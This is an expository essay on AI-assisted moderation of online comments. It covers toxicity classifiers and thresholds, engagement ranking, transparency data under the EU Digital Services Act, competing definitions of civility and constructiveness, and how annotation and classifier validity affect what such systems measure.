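# AI moderation of online discussion and the meaning of "constructive"

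## How online discussion is moderated, and the jobs given to AI

Content moderation means deciding what to do with the things people post online. The best-known option is to remove a post. A platform can also show it to fewer people (demotion), label it, rank it above or below other posts, ask its author to reconsider the wording, or have a facilitator reply. Volunteers, paid staff and software all do this work, and software's share has grown.

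The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, traces automated moderation from spam filters and lists of banned words, through tools that match uploads against known child-abuse and terrorist material, to the AI that Facebook described in 2017 for finding violent extremist posts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. When the pandemic abruptly cut the number of human moderators at work in 2020, platforms relied more on automation, and EFF says this emergency arrangement became permanent. AI now also orders feeds, suggests milder wording, and sometimes mediates arguments.

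### One comment's path

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council plans to open a homeless shelter beside a primary school. A reader comments, "Only an idiot would put it there. Who on the council is getting paid for this?" The comment contains an insult, an accusation without evidence and an implicit but fair question about how the council chose the site. The platform in this example is a composite, since few real platforms have every moderation step described here.

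Before readers can comment, a news outlet decides whether to open the story to comments at all. The Guardian does not usually open comments on particularly divisive subjects (Rajadesingan, 2026, *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*). A shelter beside a school might well be such a subject.

If comments are open, the next step is often a classifier, a model that scores text for a quality such as toxicity. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the widely used classifier Perspective, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Developers train a classifier on examples people have judged, and it then estimates the probability that a new comment has the same quality. Moderators can easily misread a score of 0.9, which means "very probably toxic", as "extremely toxic".

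The system acts on a comment when its score is above a threshold that somebody has set. Early documentation for Coral, a commenting tool for news sites, gives a default threshold of 0.8, which each publisher could change. If the shelter comment scored above the threshold, Coral warned the commenter that it might be toxic and offered a chance to edit it. A revision that scored below the threshold appeared as normal, while one that stayed above it went to a queue where a moderator, who could see the score, made the final decision.

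A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a contribution that it flags although the contribution does not meet the definition, and a false negative is one that meets the definition but is not flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both unless the classifier perfectly separates contributions that meet the definition from those that do not. False positives can be very common in particular groups or languages. According to EFF, internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked indicated that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time.

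A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss many violations. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 comments break the rules, and a classifier flags 54 comments, 52 of them correctly. Its precision (the share of flags that are right) is 96%, but its recall (the share of violations that it catches) is only 52%. Its accuracy is still 99.95%, because it makes only 50 mistakes in 100,000 comments. These rates match Facebook's self-reported figures for the second half of 2025, which *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists as accuracy 1.00, precision 0.96 and recall 0.52. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content, which is hard to take at face value.

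A large language model (LLM), a general text model that can judge or rewrite a post from written instructions, can also do the classifier's job. The platform gives it the comment and a rule, such as "remove personal attacks on private individuals, but allow harsh criticism of officials". The model returns a verdict and, if asked, a reason. The platform can then change its policy by editing a sentence, whereas a conventional classifier may need a new set of labelled examples. Under the example rule, the model should remove the shelter comment if "idiot" refers to the neighbour who first suggested the site, but allow it if the word refers to a councillor.

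Many systems leave the final decision to human moderators. At the New York Times, moderators used to read every comment before publication. After the newspaper adopted a Jigsaw system in 2017, as Rajadesingan describes, a model trained on the moderators' past decisions estimated each comment's probability of rejection. The moderators saw the comments as dots along that scale and read samples from different parts of it. The US publisher that Barnoy (2026) studied in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* used AI for the narrower choice of whether to show or hide a comment while it waited for a moderator.

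How many people see a published comment depends on a ranking algorithm, which chooses the order in which posts reach each user. Ranking is also a moderation decision, though readers may never learn that it has happened. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that showing a person particular content through such a system may count as a "decision" under EU privacy law, particularly when the consequences for that person are serious.

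The usual method is engagement-based ranking: ordering posts by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. In a simple version the algorithm estimates the probability of each action, multiplies it by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a click × probability of a click) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

If a click has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, the shelter comment, with a 20% chance of a click and an 8% chance of a reply, scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. A patient explanation of the planning procedure, with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and ranks lower. A furious reply counts as much as a grateful one, so angry comments can rise because people answer them, even if nobody at the company prefers anger.

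Critics suspect that feeds of this kind deepen affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers measure that gap with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Experimenters can change the feed and see whether the gap changes. One proposed alternative, bridging-based ranking, places items higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of them.

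If a neighbour replies to a comment by calling its author heartless, a facilitator can step in, and an LLM can play this role. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) surveys work on such facilitation. The instructions given to the model matter a good deal. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), which also used LLMs to play the users, gave the moderating model different sets of instructions. Under one set, the model was to find the violations in a post and use empathy and kindness to talk its author out of such language. Under another, it was to use its authority and warn of the consequences. Both sets aim to reduce offensive language, but they rest on different ideas of how to treat a person who has used it.

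On sites that moderate only after publication, moderators often first learn of a comment when another user reports it. A classifier or an LLM can sort the reports so that the most urgent cases come first. If a moderator removes the comment, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, now requires the platform to tell the author and explain why in a "statement of reasons".

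The author can appeal to a person or a model, depending on the platform, though EFF argues that human moderators should decide all appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had challenged through internal appeals. This figure doesn't estimate the overall error rate, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case, and many with a good case never appeal. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. These bodies need to see the content at issue, but one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, complains that platforms cannot or will not hand it over in the vast majority of account-suspension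 cases.

### Why platforms automate, and how far they have gone

Companies most often cite volume as their reason for using AI in moderation, and the figures support this. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, a public register of statements of reasons, showed in September 2026 that 367 platforms had submitted 3.8 billion statements in 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Spending one minute on each would take about 44,000 eight-hour shifts a day, not counting the time needed to review posts that were found acceptable.

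The same page classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. This is the best official figure available, but it has to be read with care, partly because most of the decisions have nothing to do with discussion. Maynard, who published an analysis of the database on a personal website, finds that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of the entries, nearly all of them product listings. Trujillo and colleagues count 630 million statements filed by the eight largest social media platforms together in the second half of 2025.

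Platforms also differ in how they fill in the form. The database has separate fields for automated detection and automated decision, so a post that software found and a person removed should not count as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own transparency reports describe extensive automation. X marked almost all of its decisions as not automated even though it made them almost instantly. The Commission was still discussing such inconsistencies with the platforms at a workshop on 2 December 2026. The 43% therefore shows that decisions without a human are routine on an enormous scale, but it is a poor guide to any one conversation. Figures for single platforms are more informative. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the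 EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

Cost, like volume, gives platforms a reason to use AI for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta is cutting its use of outside moderators in favour of LLM-based systems. The Financial Times expects the change to save billions a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the models make fewer mistakes.

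Saving on moderation does not have to reduce discussion. Rajadesingan found that after the New York Times introduced its system, the paper opened more articles to comments, and the quality of published comments hardly changed across eight measures. The biggest increases were mostly in soft news, not on the social issues where moderation is hardest. The study compared a single newspaper before and after the change, so other changes at the paper may explain part of the result. It also did not include comments that moderators rejected.

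The DSA adds pressure by requiring platforms to let anyone report content they consider illegal, and to give priority to reports from expert bodies known as trusted flaggers. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also manage "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content. A company can in principle meet these duties with people alone, but is unlikely to try when it has 21 million decisions to make a day.

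Human moderators also look at horrific material, often for little pay and, in EFF's words, with "devastating mental health consequences". EFF considers sparing them this work the main benefit of automation, though the people who label examples to train the models see much the same material.

### The definition somebody has to choose

None of these reasons establishes what the machines should look for. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* questions whether platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively. How much this doubt matters depends on the job. When a filter removes the same advertisement for counterfeit handbags from 500 comment threads, hardly anyone except the seller objects, and engineers can debate error rates without first agreeing on what makes a good conversation.

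Agreement drops quickly after that. Barnoy showed 863 registered users real comments that fell under violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private details), hate speech, sexual explicitness or personal attacks. In 8,588 judgments, they chose to publish about two-thirds of the time. Their choices were closer to the AI system's sorting than to the professional moderators' final decisions, with the most disagreement over hate speech. Barnoy does not treat any of the three sets of decisions as the correct one, which seems right, since the moderators were applying a publisher's policy and the users were not.

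Products can define the same label differently. Disqus, a commenting service, filters toxic comments using scores from Jigsaw's Perspective model, but its definition of "toxic" differs from Jigsaw's. Disqus tells its customers that a toxic comment has at least two properties from a list that includes abuse and trolling.

Promoting good comments requires even more agreement. Rajadesingan reviews research on a "comment gap" at the New York Times, where journalists single out comments that are conciliatory, articulate and diverse, while readers reward direct, confrontational ones that match their own politics. A system trained on the journalists' choices would probably rank the shelter comment low, and one trained on readers' votes might rank it first. A third, built to find questions the council should answer, could keep the comment's second sentence and ask its author to drop the first. All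 three could be described as promoting "constructive" discussion.

In practice, the company usually makes the choice. According to the European Commission, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 on their own rules, and only the remaining 1% on reports of illegal content. When a platform tries to promote constructive talk, somebody has to decide what "constructive" means for millions of people who disagree about it. Who should decide, and how could anyone else check that the system follows that decision?

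## What "civil" and "constructive" have been taken to mean

Researchers have defined both "civil" and "constructive" in conflicting ways. Several definitions come with a coding sheet, a list of questions that a reader answers about each message, and the sheets show exactly where the definitions differ.

### Politeness, or respect for people's standing

In everyday use, civility mostly means good manners. Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, objects that this meaning ignores how heated argument can benefit a democracy. She uses "politeness" to mean etiquette and defines civility as respect for the collective traditions of democracy. On her account, a driver who cuts someone off on the highway is rude but not necessarily uncivil, because cutting someone off does not harm the common good. People are uncivil when they threaten democracy, deny others their freedoms or stereotype social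 groups.

Her coders read 268 messages from political newsgroups, the discussion boards of the early internet. They marked a message as impolite if it contained, for example, name-calling, hyperbole, vulgarity, sarcasm or shouting in capitals. They marked it as uncivil if its author threatened democracy (say, by proposing to overthrow a government by force), assigned someone a stereotype, or threatened other people's rights. A single instance was enough for either label. They found 59 impolite messages (22%) and 38 uncivil ones (14%). In total, 80 messages were impolite, uncivil or both, which means that only 17 were both. A filter that caught exactly the impolite messages would therefore have missed 21 of the 38 uncivil ones and caught 42 that were not uncivil.

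However, the coding sheet gives "liberal" as an example of a mild stereotyping label, and stereotypes account for more than two-thirds of the uncivil messages. The 14% figure therefore depends heavily on whether dismissively calling someone a liberal really attacks democracy.

Rossini (2022), in *Beyond Incivility*, draws a similar distinction but uses the terms differently. For her, incivility is a matter of tone, so removing the swear word or insult makes a comment civil without changing its claim. She calls the more serious offence intolerance, which covers discrimination, violent threats and attempts to deny people their rights. "People on welfare should not be allowed to vote" is intolerant however gently someone puts it. Rossini's "incivility" is roughly Papacharissi's "impoliteness", so anyone comparing rates of incivility across studies has to read the coding sheets first.

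Rossini's coders applied the distinction to 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, some on Facebook and some on news sites. They found 37.8% of the comments uncivil and 7.8% intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil in tone. The odds that a comment justified its opinion were about 61% higher if the comment was uncivil. The coders did not judge how good the reasons were, so this is weaker evidence for the value of rude debate than it sounds, but it is evidence against the idea that rude people have nothing to say. Rossini also argues that intolerance thrives in like-minded discussions, but her regression found no significant link between intolerance and disagreement.

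*A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* reports on 13,000 US political tweets that crowd workers labelled for impolite style and intolerant substance. Classifiers had difficulty distinguishing the two, because the task often requires an understanding of meaning and society that goes well beyond spotting bad words.

### Compromise, reasons, or a better kind of conflict

"Constructive" has at least as many meanings. One comes from deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions should come out of an exchange of reasons and not just a count of votes. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could accept its consequences, and that people discover such norms by giving and criticising reasons. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, turned his account into the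 Discourse Quality Index, a way of scoring speeches. Coders look for demands, meaning proposals about what should or should not be decided, and score only the parts of a speech that contain one. They score seven items:

| Item | Scores |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no link to the demand; 2: one complete argument; 3: two or more |
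| Content of justification | 0: the interests of a group; 1: neutral; 2: the common good, as the greatest good of the greatest number or as help for the worst off |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: no openly negative or positive ones; 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for other people's demands | The same three scores |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions but degrades them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them |
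| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to a different debate; 2: offers a compromise on the matter at hand |

"Constructive" here means moving towards an agreement. When two of the researchers tried the index on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues, all 56 relevant speeches scored 0 on that item. Because the item did not distinguish between speeches, they left it out of the combined index, which added up justification, appeals to the common good and respect for groups. The average speech scored about 4 out of 6, even though no speaker compromised.

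They also left out sincerity, because nobody can observe it, and politeness, because courtesies are often institutional habits that reveal little about genuine respect. The index has no agreed pass mark, and Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has not produced thresholds for high and low quality. A moderation system needs a threshold, although scholars can compare parliaments without one.

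For news comments, "constructive" usually has more to do with reasons than with compromise. *The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus* (Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition on an online survey of what the word means. Respondents associated constructive comments with evidence, new perspectives and informed questions, and non-constructive comments with blame, emotional reactions and excessive flattery. In the resulting definition, a constructive comment is relevant to the article, aims at civil dialogue and does more than provoke emotion. It typically addresses specific points and supports them with appropriate evidence.

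For *Classifying Constructive Comments* (2020), Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues had crowd workers judge 12,000 comments from a Canadian newspaper and tick the traits they saw in each. The best predictors of a constructive rating were encouraging dialogue and offering a solution. Lack of substance was by far the strongest predictor of a non-constructive rating, and disrespect and provocation counted for only about a third as much. A comment from the earlier corpus fits this pattern. It called Donald Trump a "racist buffoon", insulted Hillary Clinton too, and asked for a better female candidate next time. All three raters found it toxic, and two of them also found it constructive. A professional moderator judged it both toxic and constructive.

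Scholars of conflict and peacebuilding apply "constructive" to the course of a dispute. The social psychologist Morton Deutsch, in *The Resolution of Conflict* (1973), called a conflict constructive when everyone involved is satisfied with the outcome and feels they have gained, and destructive when they feel they have lost. John Paul Lederach, a scholar and practitioner of peacebuilding, treats conflict as a normal part of life and tries to change the relationships and institutions that make it violent. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe wants politics to turn enemies, who try to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She calls this kind of conflict "agonistic". These ideas don't help a moderator much in judging a single comment, since the same angry post might start a useful argument in one thread and a feud in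 another.

### Three comments under four definitions

The shelter beside the primary school makes it possible to compare the definitions. Suppose three readers respond to the story:

- **A polite slur:** "I have nothing against homeless people, but they are happier among their own kind. Could the council please find them somewhere away from families?"
- **A furious complaint:** "What a bloody disgrace. You clowns held the only hearing at ten on a Tuesday morning, when anyone with a job was at work. Hold another in the evening, so the whole town can have its say!"
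- **A friendly remark:** "Lovely article, thank you! Have a great weekend, everyone."

The table is based on Papacharissi's two lists, the combined Discourse Quality Index (scored from 0 to 6), and the definition of a constructive news comment. Trained coders might disagree on a point or two.

| Comment | Politeness | Civility as democratic respect | Discourse Quality Index | Constructive news comment |
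|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite slur | Polite | Uncivil | 2 | Probably not |
| Furious complaint | Impolite | Civil | 4 | Yes |
| Friendly remark | Polite | Civil | No score | No |

The slur passes as polite because it contains no insult or swear word. It fails Papacharissi's civility test because it stereotypes a social group, and Rossini would call it intolerant. The words "bloody" and "clowns" make the complaint impolite, but it attacks nobody's rights or standing.

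The index separates the two for a different reason. The complaint gets 2 points for a complete argument (an evening hearing would let working people attend), 1 for appealing to the whole town's interest and 1 for implicit respect towards the people it wants to help. It loses no points for calling councillors clowns, because the combined index leaves out respect for other people's demands. The slur gets 1 point for a weak reason and, surprisingly, 1 for implicit respect, because its contempt for homeless people is veiled and the written rule excludes only openly negative statements.

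The friendly remark makes no demand, so the index does not apply to it. As a news comment it lacks substance, and Kolhatkar and colleagues use a very similar thank-you note as an example of a non-constructive comment. The slur is harder to classify under their definition. It offers no evidence and shows little respect, but it is on topic and makes a proposal, which their raters gave considerable weight.

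Two platforms could therefore make opposite decisions and both truthfully tell their users that they enforce civility. A platform that removes impolite comments would delete the complaint and keep the slur, while one that enforces democratic respect would delete the slur and keep the complaint.

### The case against civility rules

A politeness rule can remove comments from people who could not leave work to attend a hearing. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young raised a more general form of this objection. Her essay *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* presents an argument between a deliberative democrat, who wants opponents to reason together, and an activist, who distrusts that approach. In a passage that Fung (2005) quotes in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, the activist argues that processes that look properly deliberative usually favour the powerful when structural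 inequalities shape both procedures and outcomes. The Portuguese translation of Young's essay, *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014), opens with gains that courageous activism won, including the eight-hour day and votes for women.

Young's objection also applies to people who are allowed to join a discussion. She distinguished keeping people out from letting them in but not taking their way of speaking seriously, which she called internal exclusion. This can happen when people "falsely identify objectivity with calm", a phrase that Internet: Knowledge and Community's *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*, a page from a college course, attributes to her. Staying calm is easy for someone with little at stake, but a person facing eviction may not manage it, and a civility rule then penalises them for how much the decision matters to them.

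In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young disputes that citizens must set aside their particular affiliations to deliberate. The Discourse Quality Index, however, gives 0 to an argument from a group's interests and 2 to one from the common good. A disabled resident who explains how a policy affects disabled people scores 0 unless she also connects her case to the good of society or presents it as help for the least advantaged.

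Rossini argues that people in power have called protests uncivil in order to dismiss them. Arguments like this rest more on history and examples than on measurement, so they don't establish how often a given rule silences the less powerful. But they do shift the burden of proof to the platform, which can't assume that a rule is neutral just because it applies the same wording to everyone.

Defenders of deliberation have several replies. The deliberative democrat in Young's dialogue suggests designing the process so that inequality matters less, and the activist answers that this hides inequality when it should be exposed. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends a version of deliberative democracy and challenges activism in turn. Robertson (2001), in *Why Can’t We Have It All?*, accepts much of Young's case but points out that she treats deliberation mainly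 as a guide for citizens' action, though it can also serve as a standard for criticising society. This seems right. The complaint about the Tuesday hearing has force because a fair hearing would have included people with jobs. Young's essay ends by asserting that democratic theory needs both deliberation and activism, as Drake (2007) notes in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*.

In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006), David Estlund sets out a view he calls "wide civility". He argues that where power interferes with reasoning, the boundaries of civil behaviour widen, and sharp or disruptive expression can fall within them as a remedy. There is then no general presumption against it. This is difficult for a moderator to apply because someone must first judge whether power has distorted the discussion, and in a bitter dispute both sides will say that it has.

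Mouffe drops the deliberative ideal altogether, while Young stays closer to it (Scudder, 2015). Mouffe argues that every consensus excludes somebody and that democratic politics consists of lasting disagreement. If so, the "constructive politics" item of the index penalises what she considers democratic, since it gives 0 to speakers who simply stand by their position. Steenbergen and colleagues say that consensus is an aim and not a necessity, but their scoring still rewards movement towards it. Mouffe does require adversaries to accept each other's right to take part, which brings her nearer to Papacharissi's idea of civility than her hostility to consensus might suggest.

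In *Mere Civility* (2017), the political theorist Teresa Bejan defends "mere civility", the minimum of respectful behaviour, often grudging, that keeps people in conversation with opponents they may despise. It does not require them to sound calm. Bejan draws on Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island, who thought most of his neighbours' religions damnable and told them so, but insisted on living and arguing with them.

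This low standard answers part of Young's worry, because angry people can meet it. Rossini also cites Bejan's point that people regard incivility as intolerable, but not impoliteness. Calling someone uncivil comes close to saying that they have no place in the discussion, which is a good reason to set the standard low. But someone still has to set the minimum, and communities differ about which behaviour makes further talk impossible.

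### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists have a method for separating these disputes. Robert Adcock and David Collier set it out in 2001, and Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to computational systems in 2021. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) summarises the steps. A researcher begins with a broad and often contested concept, such as civility. They narrow it to a construct, an explicit definition of what they want to measure. Then they build an instrument, the procedure that produces the scores.

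Papacharissi's construct is respect for the collective traditions of democracy, and the instrument is three questions and two trained readers. Young's objection to prizing calm is about the choice of construct, whereas the doubt about counting "liberal" as a stereotype is about the instrument. A better coding sheet could settle that doubt without anyone changing their view of democracy.

An instrument is valid if evidence supports reading its scores as measurements of the construct. Validity is different from reliability, which means getting consistent scores. The two coders of the Commons debate agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgments, but coders can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. To test validity, researchers check, among other things, whether an instrument covers the whole construct, whether its scores match other measures of the same thing, and whether it mistakenly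 measures something else.

Kolhatkar and colleagues ran several checks of this last kind on their 12,000 comments. Raters might call a comment constructive because they agree with it, and the correlation between the two was 0.56. So the researchers took comments that divided the raters, picked one rater who agreed with the view and one who disagreed, and compared their labels. The pairs gave the same verdict on constructiveness 81% of the time, which agreement with the comment alone could not explain. Still, the labels were less consistent on these divisive comments, where moderators most need them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency that allows for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.57 for the pairs, against an average of 0.71 for the whole collection.

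Constructiveness was also almost unrelated to toxicity as scored by Jigsaw's Perspective, with a correlation of −0.02. In the smaller set that Kolhatkar and Taboada describe in *Constructive Language in News Comments*, 18% of the constructive comments were toxic, against 21% of the others. But the newspaper had already removed the worst comments, so the relationship might be different in an unmoderated forum. Length may also be mistaken for constructiveness. Measures of length were the best predictors of constructiveness among the simpler models in the 2020 work, so a commenter could have fooled such a model by padding a comment.

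Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes a prediction that the comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies that cast doubt on this prediction. In an experiment, removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, and in an observational study, toxic Twitter conversations grew larger and deeper reply trees than others. Some readers may well have left those conversations while others joined. If so, whether a comment drives people away depends on the reader as well as the text, and a score computed from the text alone cannot capture that.

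A tool can also measure one concept reasonably well and another poorly. Many researchers have used Perspective's toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility, often without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. When one team compared the scores with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, the highest F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A platform that buys a toxicity score to enforce a civility policy needs separate evidence that the score measures civility as the policy defines it.

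## From a definition to labelled comments

A conventional classifier learns from labelled comments, not from a definition. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, says the toxicity score reflects how similar a comment is to comments that people have called toxic or likely to make them leave the discussion. The practical meaning of "toxic" or "constructive" therefore depends on the developers who choose the comments and write the questions, and on the annotators who answer them.

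### Asking people what is constructive

The constructive comments corpus from Simon Fraser University (SFU) in Canada shows how much the questions matter, because Kolhatkar and colleagues collected labels twice and changed the questions in between. They started with 663,173 reader comments on opinion articles that the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* published between 2012 and 2016. For the first round, they took 1,121 comments, about 100 from each of ten articles on subjects such as the federal budget and the Apple Watch. They used only comments that opened a thread, which an annotator can judge without reading any others, so the corpus is a poor guide to replies, where people argue with each other.

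Seventy-two annotators on a crowdsourcing site gave 4,238 judgments for 5 cents each. They read the article, marked each comment as constructive or not, and gave it one of four toxicity levels. At least three people judged every comment. To catch careless workers, the researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves and let annotators continue only if their answers matched the researchers' own. This check can also exclude careful annotators who disagree with the researchers about what is constructive.

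The labels were not very consistent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for constructiveness and only 0.18 for toxicity, perhaps because people differed on where "mildly toxic" ended and "toxic" began. A professional moderator reviewed 222 of the comments and agreed with the crowd about constructiveness 78% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the crowd had called a comment constructive, and the moderator thought it had too little content, offered no real solution or merely assigned blame.

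For the second round, of 12,000 comments, Kolhatkar and colleagues split the question into parts. Annotators said whether they agreed with the comment. They ticked any constructive traits: it offers a solution, makes specific points, gives evidence, tells a personal story, or adds something substantial that encourages dialogue. They also ticked any non-constructive traits: it is irrelevant, disrespects other people's views, lacks substance, or is sarcastic or provocative. Then they judged whether the comment was constructive overall.

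Alpha rose to 0.71. The checklist probably helped, since it made annotators consider the same things before deciding. But the researchers also raised the pay to 8 cents, accepted only experienced workers with a good record, and required 70% accuracy on the check questions, so it is hard to say how much the checklist contributed. It may even have inflated the agreement, if annotators gave the verdict that matched most of their ticks. A moderator who reviewed 100 of these comments agreed with the crowd on 87% of them but was again stricter. For example, the crowd had accepted "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted" as constructive, but the moderator objected that it was short, offered no solution and left no room for other views.

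The researchers then combined the three to five answers for each comment into one label. They called a comment constructive if more than half of its annotators did, which gave 6,516 constructive comments and 5,484 others. Annotators were unanimous on two-thirds of the comments and close to evenly split on 10%. A comment that three out of five annotators found constructive gets the same label as one that all five did, so a classifier trained on the labels cannot learn that the first was a close call. For the first round, the team also published every individual judgment so that others can combine them differently.

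Existing datasets are a cheaper source of labels. Kolhatkar and Taboada trained an early classifier on existing collections of arguments, and it classified 73% of news comments correctly, against a baseline of 49%. Their next attempt used about 15,000 comments that New York Times moderators had singled out for praise and about 15,000 from Yahoo News threads that annotators had found unconstructive. Because all the good examples came from one site and all the bad ones from another, a classifier could do well on this set by telling the two sites apart. A model trained on 9,600 of the new labels beat the same type of model trained on all 30,000 older examples, with an F1 score of 0.87 against 0.84 on the first-round comments.

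### Had the classifiers learned quality or length?

Kolhatkar's team trained their classifiers on 80% of the 12,000 comments and tested them on the other 20%. One model used only the number of words, the number of sentences, the average word length and the average sentence length, and it scored 0.93. BERT, a leading language model at the time, also scored 0.93. A model that used signs of argument, such as "therefore", reached 0.76, and one that used Perspective's toxicity scores reached 0.67.

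One innocent explanation is that giving evidence takes words. Professional editors also seem to favour longer comments. In a 2015 study that the team cites, the comments the New York Times highlighted averaged 127 words, and the rest averaged 82. But a model that relies on length rewards padding and tends to miss short, useful questions such as "Why not hold the hearing in the evening?"

To separate the two explanations, the team tested the models on the New York Times and Yahoo comments. The length model fell to 0.82, but BERT fell almost as far, to 0.84, so this test settles little. The models' mistakes were more informative, because a model that relies on length will give its highest scores to long comments even when it is wrong. Among the mistakes of one neural network, the correlation between score and length was 0.76, and for BERT it was 0.56. It was 0.32 for a convolutional network,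 which searches a comment for short telltale phrases and keeps only the strongest match for each.

The convolutional network's F1 score was 0.92, almost the same as the others'. Test scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer it, because the test comments came from the same collection as the training comments and relying on length worked on them too. The abstract describes the best models as effective independently of length. That is too strong given a correlation of 0.32, but the team did show that a classifier can rely on length much less and lose almost no accuracy.

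### Jigsaw's seven bridging attributes

In April 2024 Jigsaw announced bridging attributes, a set of experimental classifiers in Perspective. They give seven scores for narrower qualities instead of one score for constructiveness, and a site can use these scores to decide which comments to show first. The definitions below are Jigsaw's, as reproduced in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), with slight changes of wording. The examples are invented.

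| Attribute | A comment has it if it... | Example from the shelter thread |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | refers to interests, motivations or outlooks that its author shares with another person, group or entity | "Like the council, I want every child to get to school safely." |
| Compassion | identifies with other people's feelings, or shows concern, empathy or support for them | "It must be frightening to spend a winter night outside." |
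| Curiosity | tries to clarify something or asks follow-up questions, to understand another person or idea better | "Which other sites did the council look at?" |
| Nuance | brings in several points of view to give a full picture, or adds useful detail or context | "Parents worry about safety, but this is the only site near the clinic." |
| Personal story | uses a personal experience or story to support what it states | "I lived in a shelter near a school for a year, and nobody complained." |
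| Reasoning | makes specific or well-reasoned points that give a fuller understanding of the topic, without disrespect or provocation | "The shelter opens at seven in the evening, when the school is empty." |
| Respect | shows deference or appreciation to others, or acknowledges another person's validity | "You know this street better than I do, and I see why you're worried." |

Jigsaw's definition of reasoning also requires good manners. The furious complaint about the Tuesday hearing gives a good reason, but it also calls the councillors clowns, so it may not count as reasoning. The SFU checklist treated evidence and disrespect separately, so an annotator could tick both "gives evidence" and "disrespects others". Jigsaw's attributes also overlap with each other. When Kyrychenko and colleagues scored thousands of answers written by LLMs, reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated that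 the researchers had to merge them into one variable.

All seven attributes describe the text of a comment, so an invented personal story counts as much as a true one, and no definition requires anyone on the other side to like the comment. Only experiments can show whether such comments bridge divides. In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) take more account of what follows a post, looking for controversial posts that resist toxic replies. They find that this is not the same as looking for posts with low toxicity, since a mild remark can start a vicious argument.

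Jigsaw built its classifiers on LLMs. According to a TIME article excerpted on the research blog beSpacific, older systems needed millions of labelled examples to detect even simple forms of toxicity, while LLMs can recognise complex qualities from the start and are much cheaper to adjust. The SFU classifiers used only 9,600 examples, however, so millions were not always necessary. Developers who use LLMs still need human labels to check whether the scores are right.

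### Seven annotators and a weekly meeting

*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock et al., 2024) describes how Jigsaw and its partners produced labels for this purpose. They began with more than 20 candidate concepts and ran two pilot studies, each with 40 crowd workers. In the first, agreement among the workers (alpha) ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, little better than chance. In the second, after the researchers rewrote the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43.

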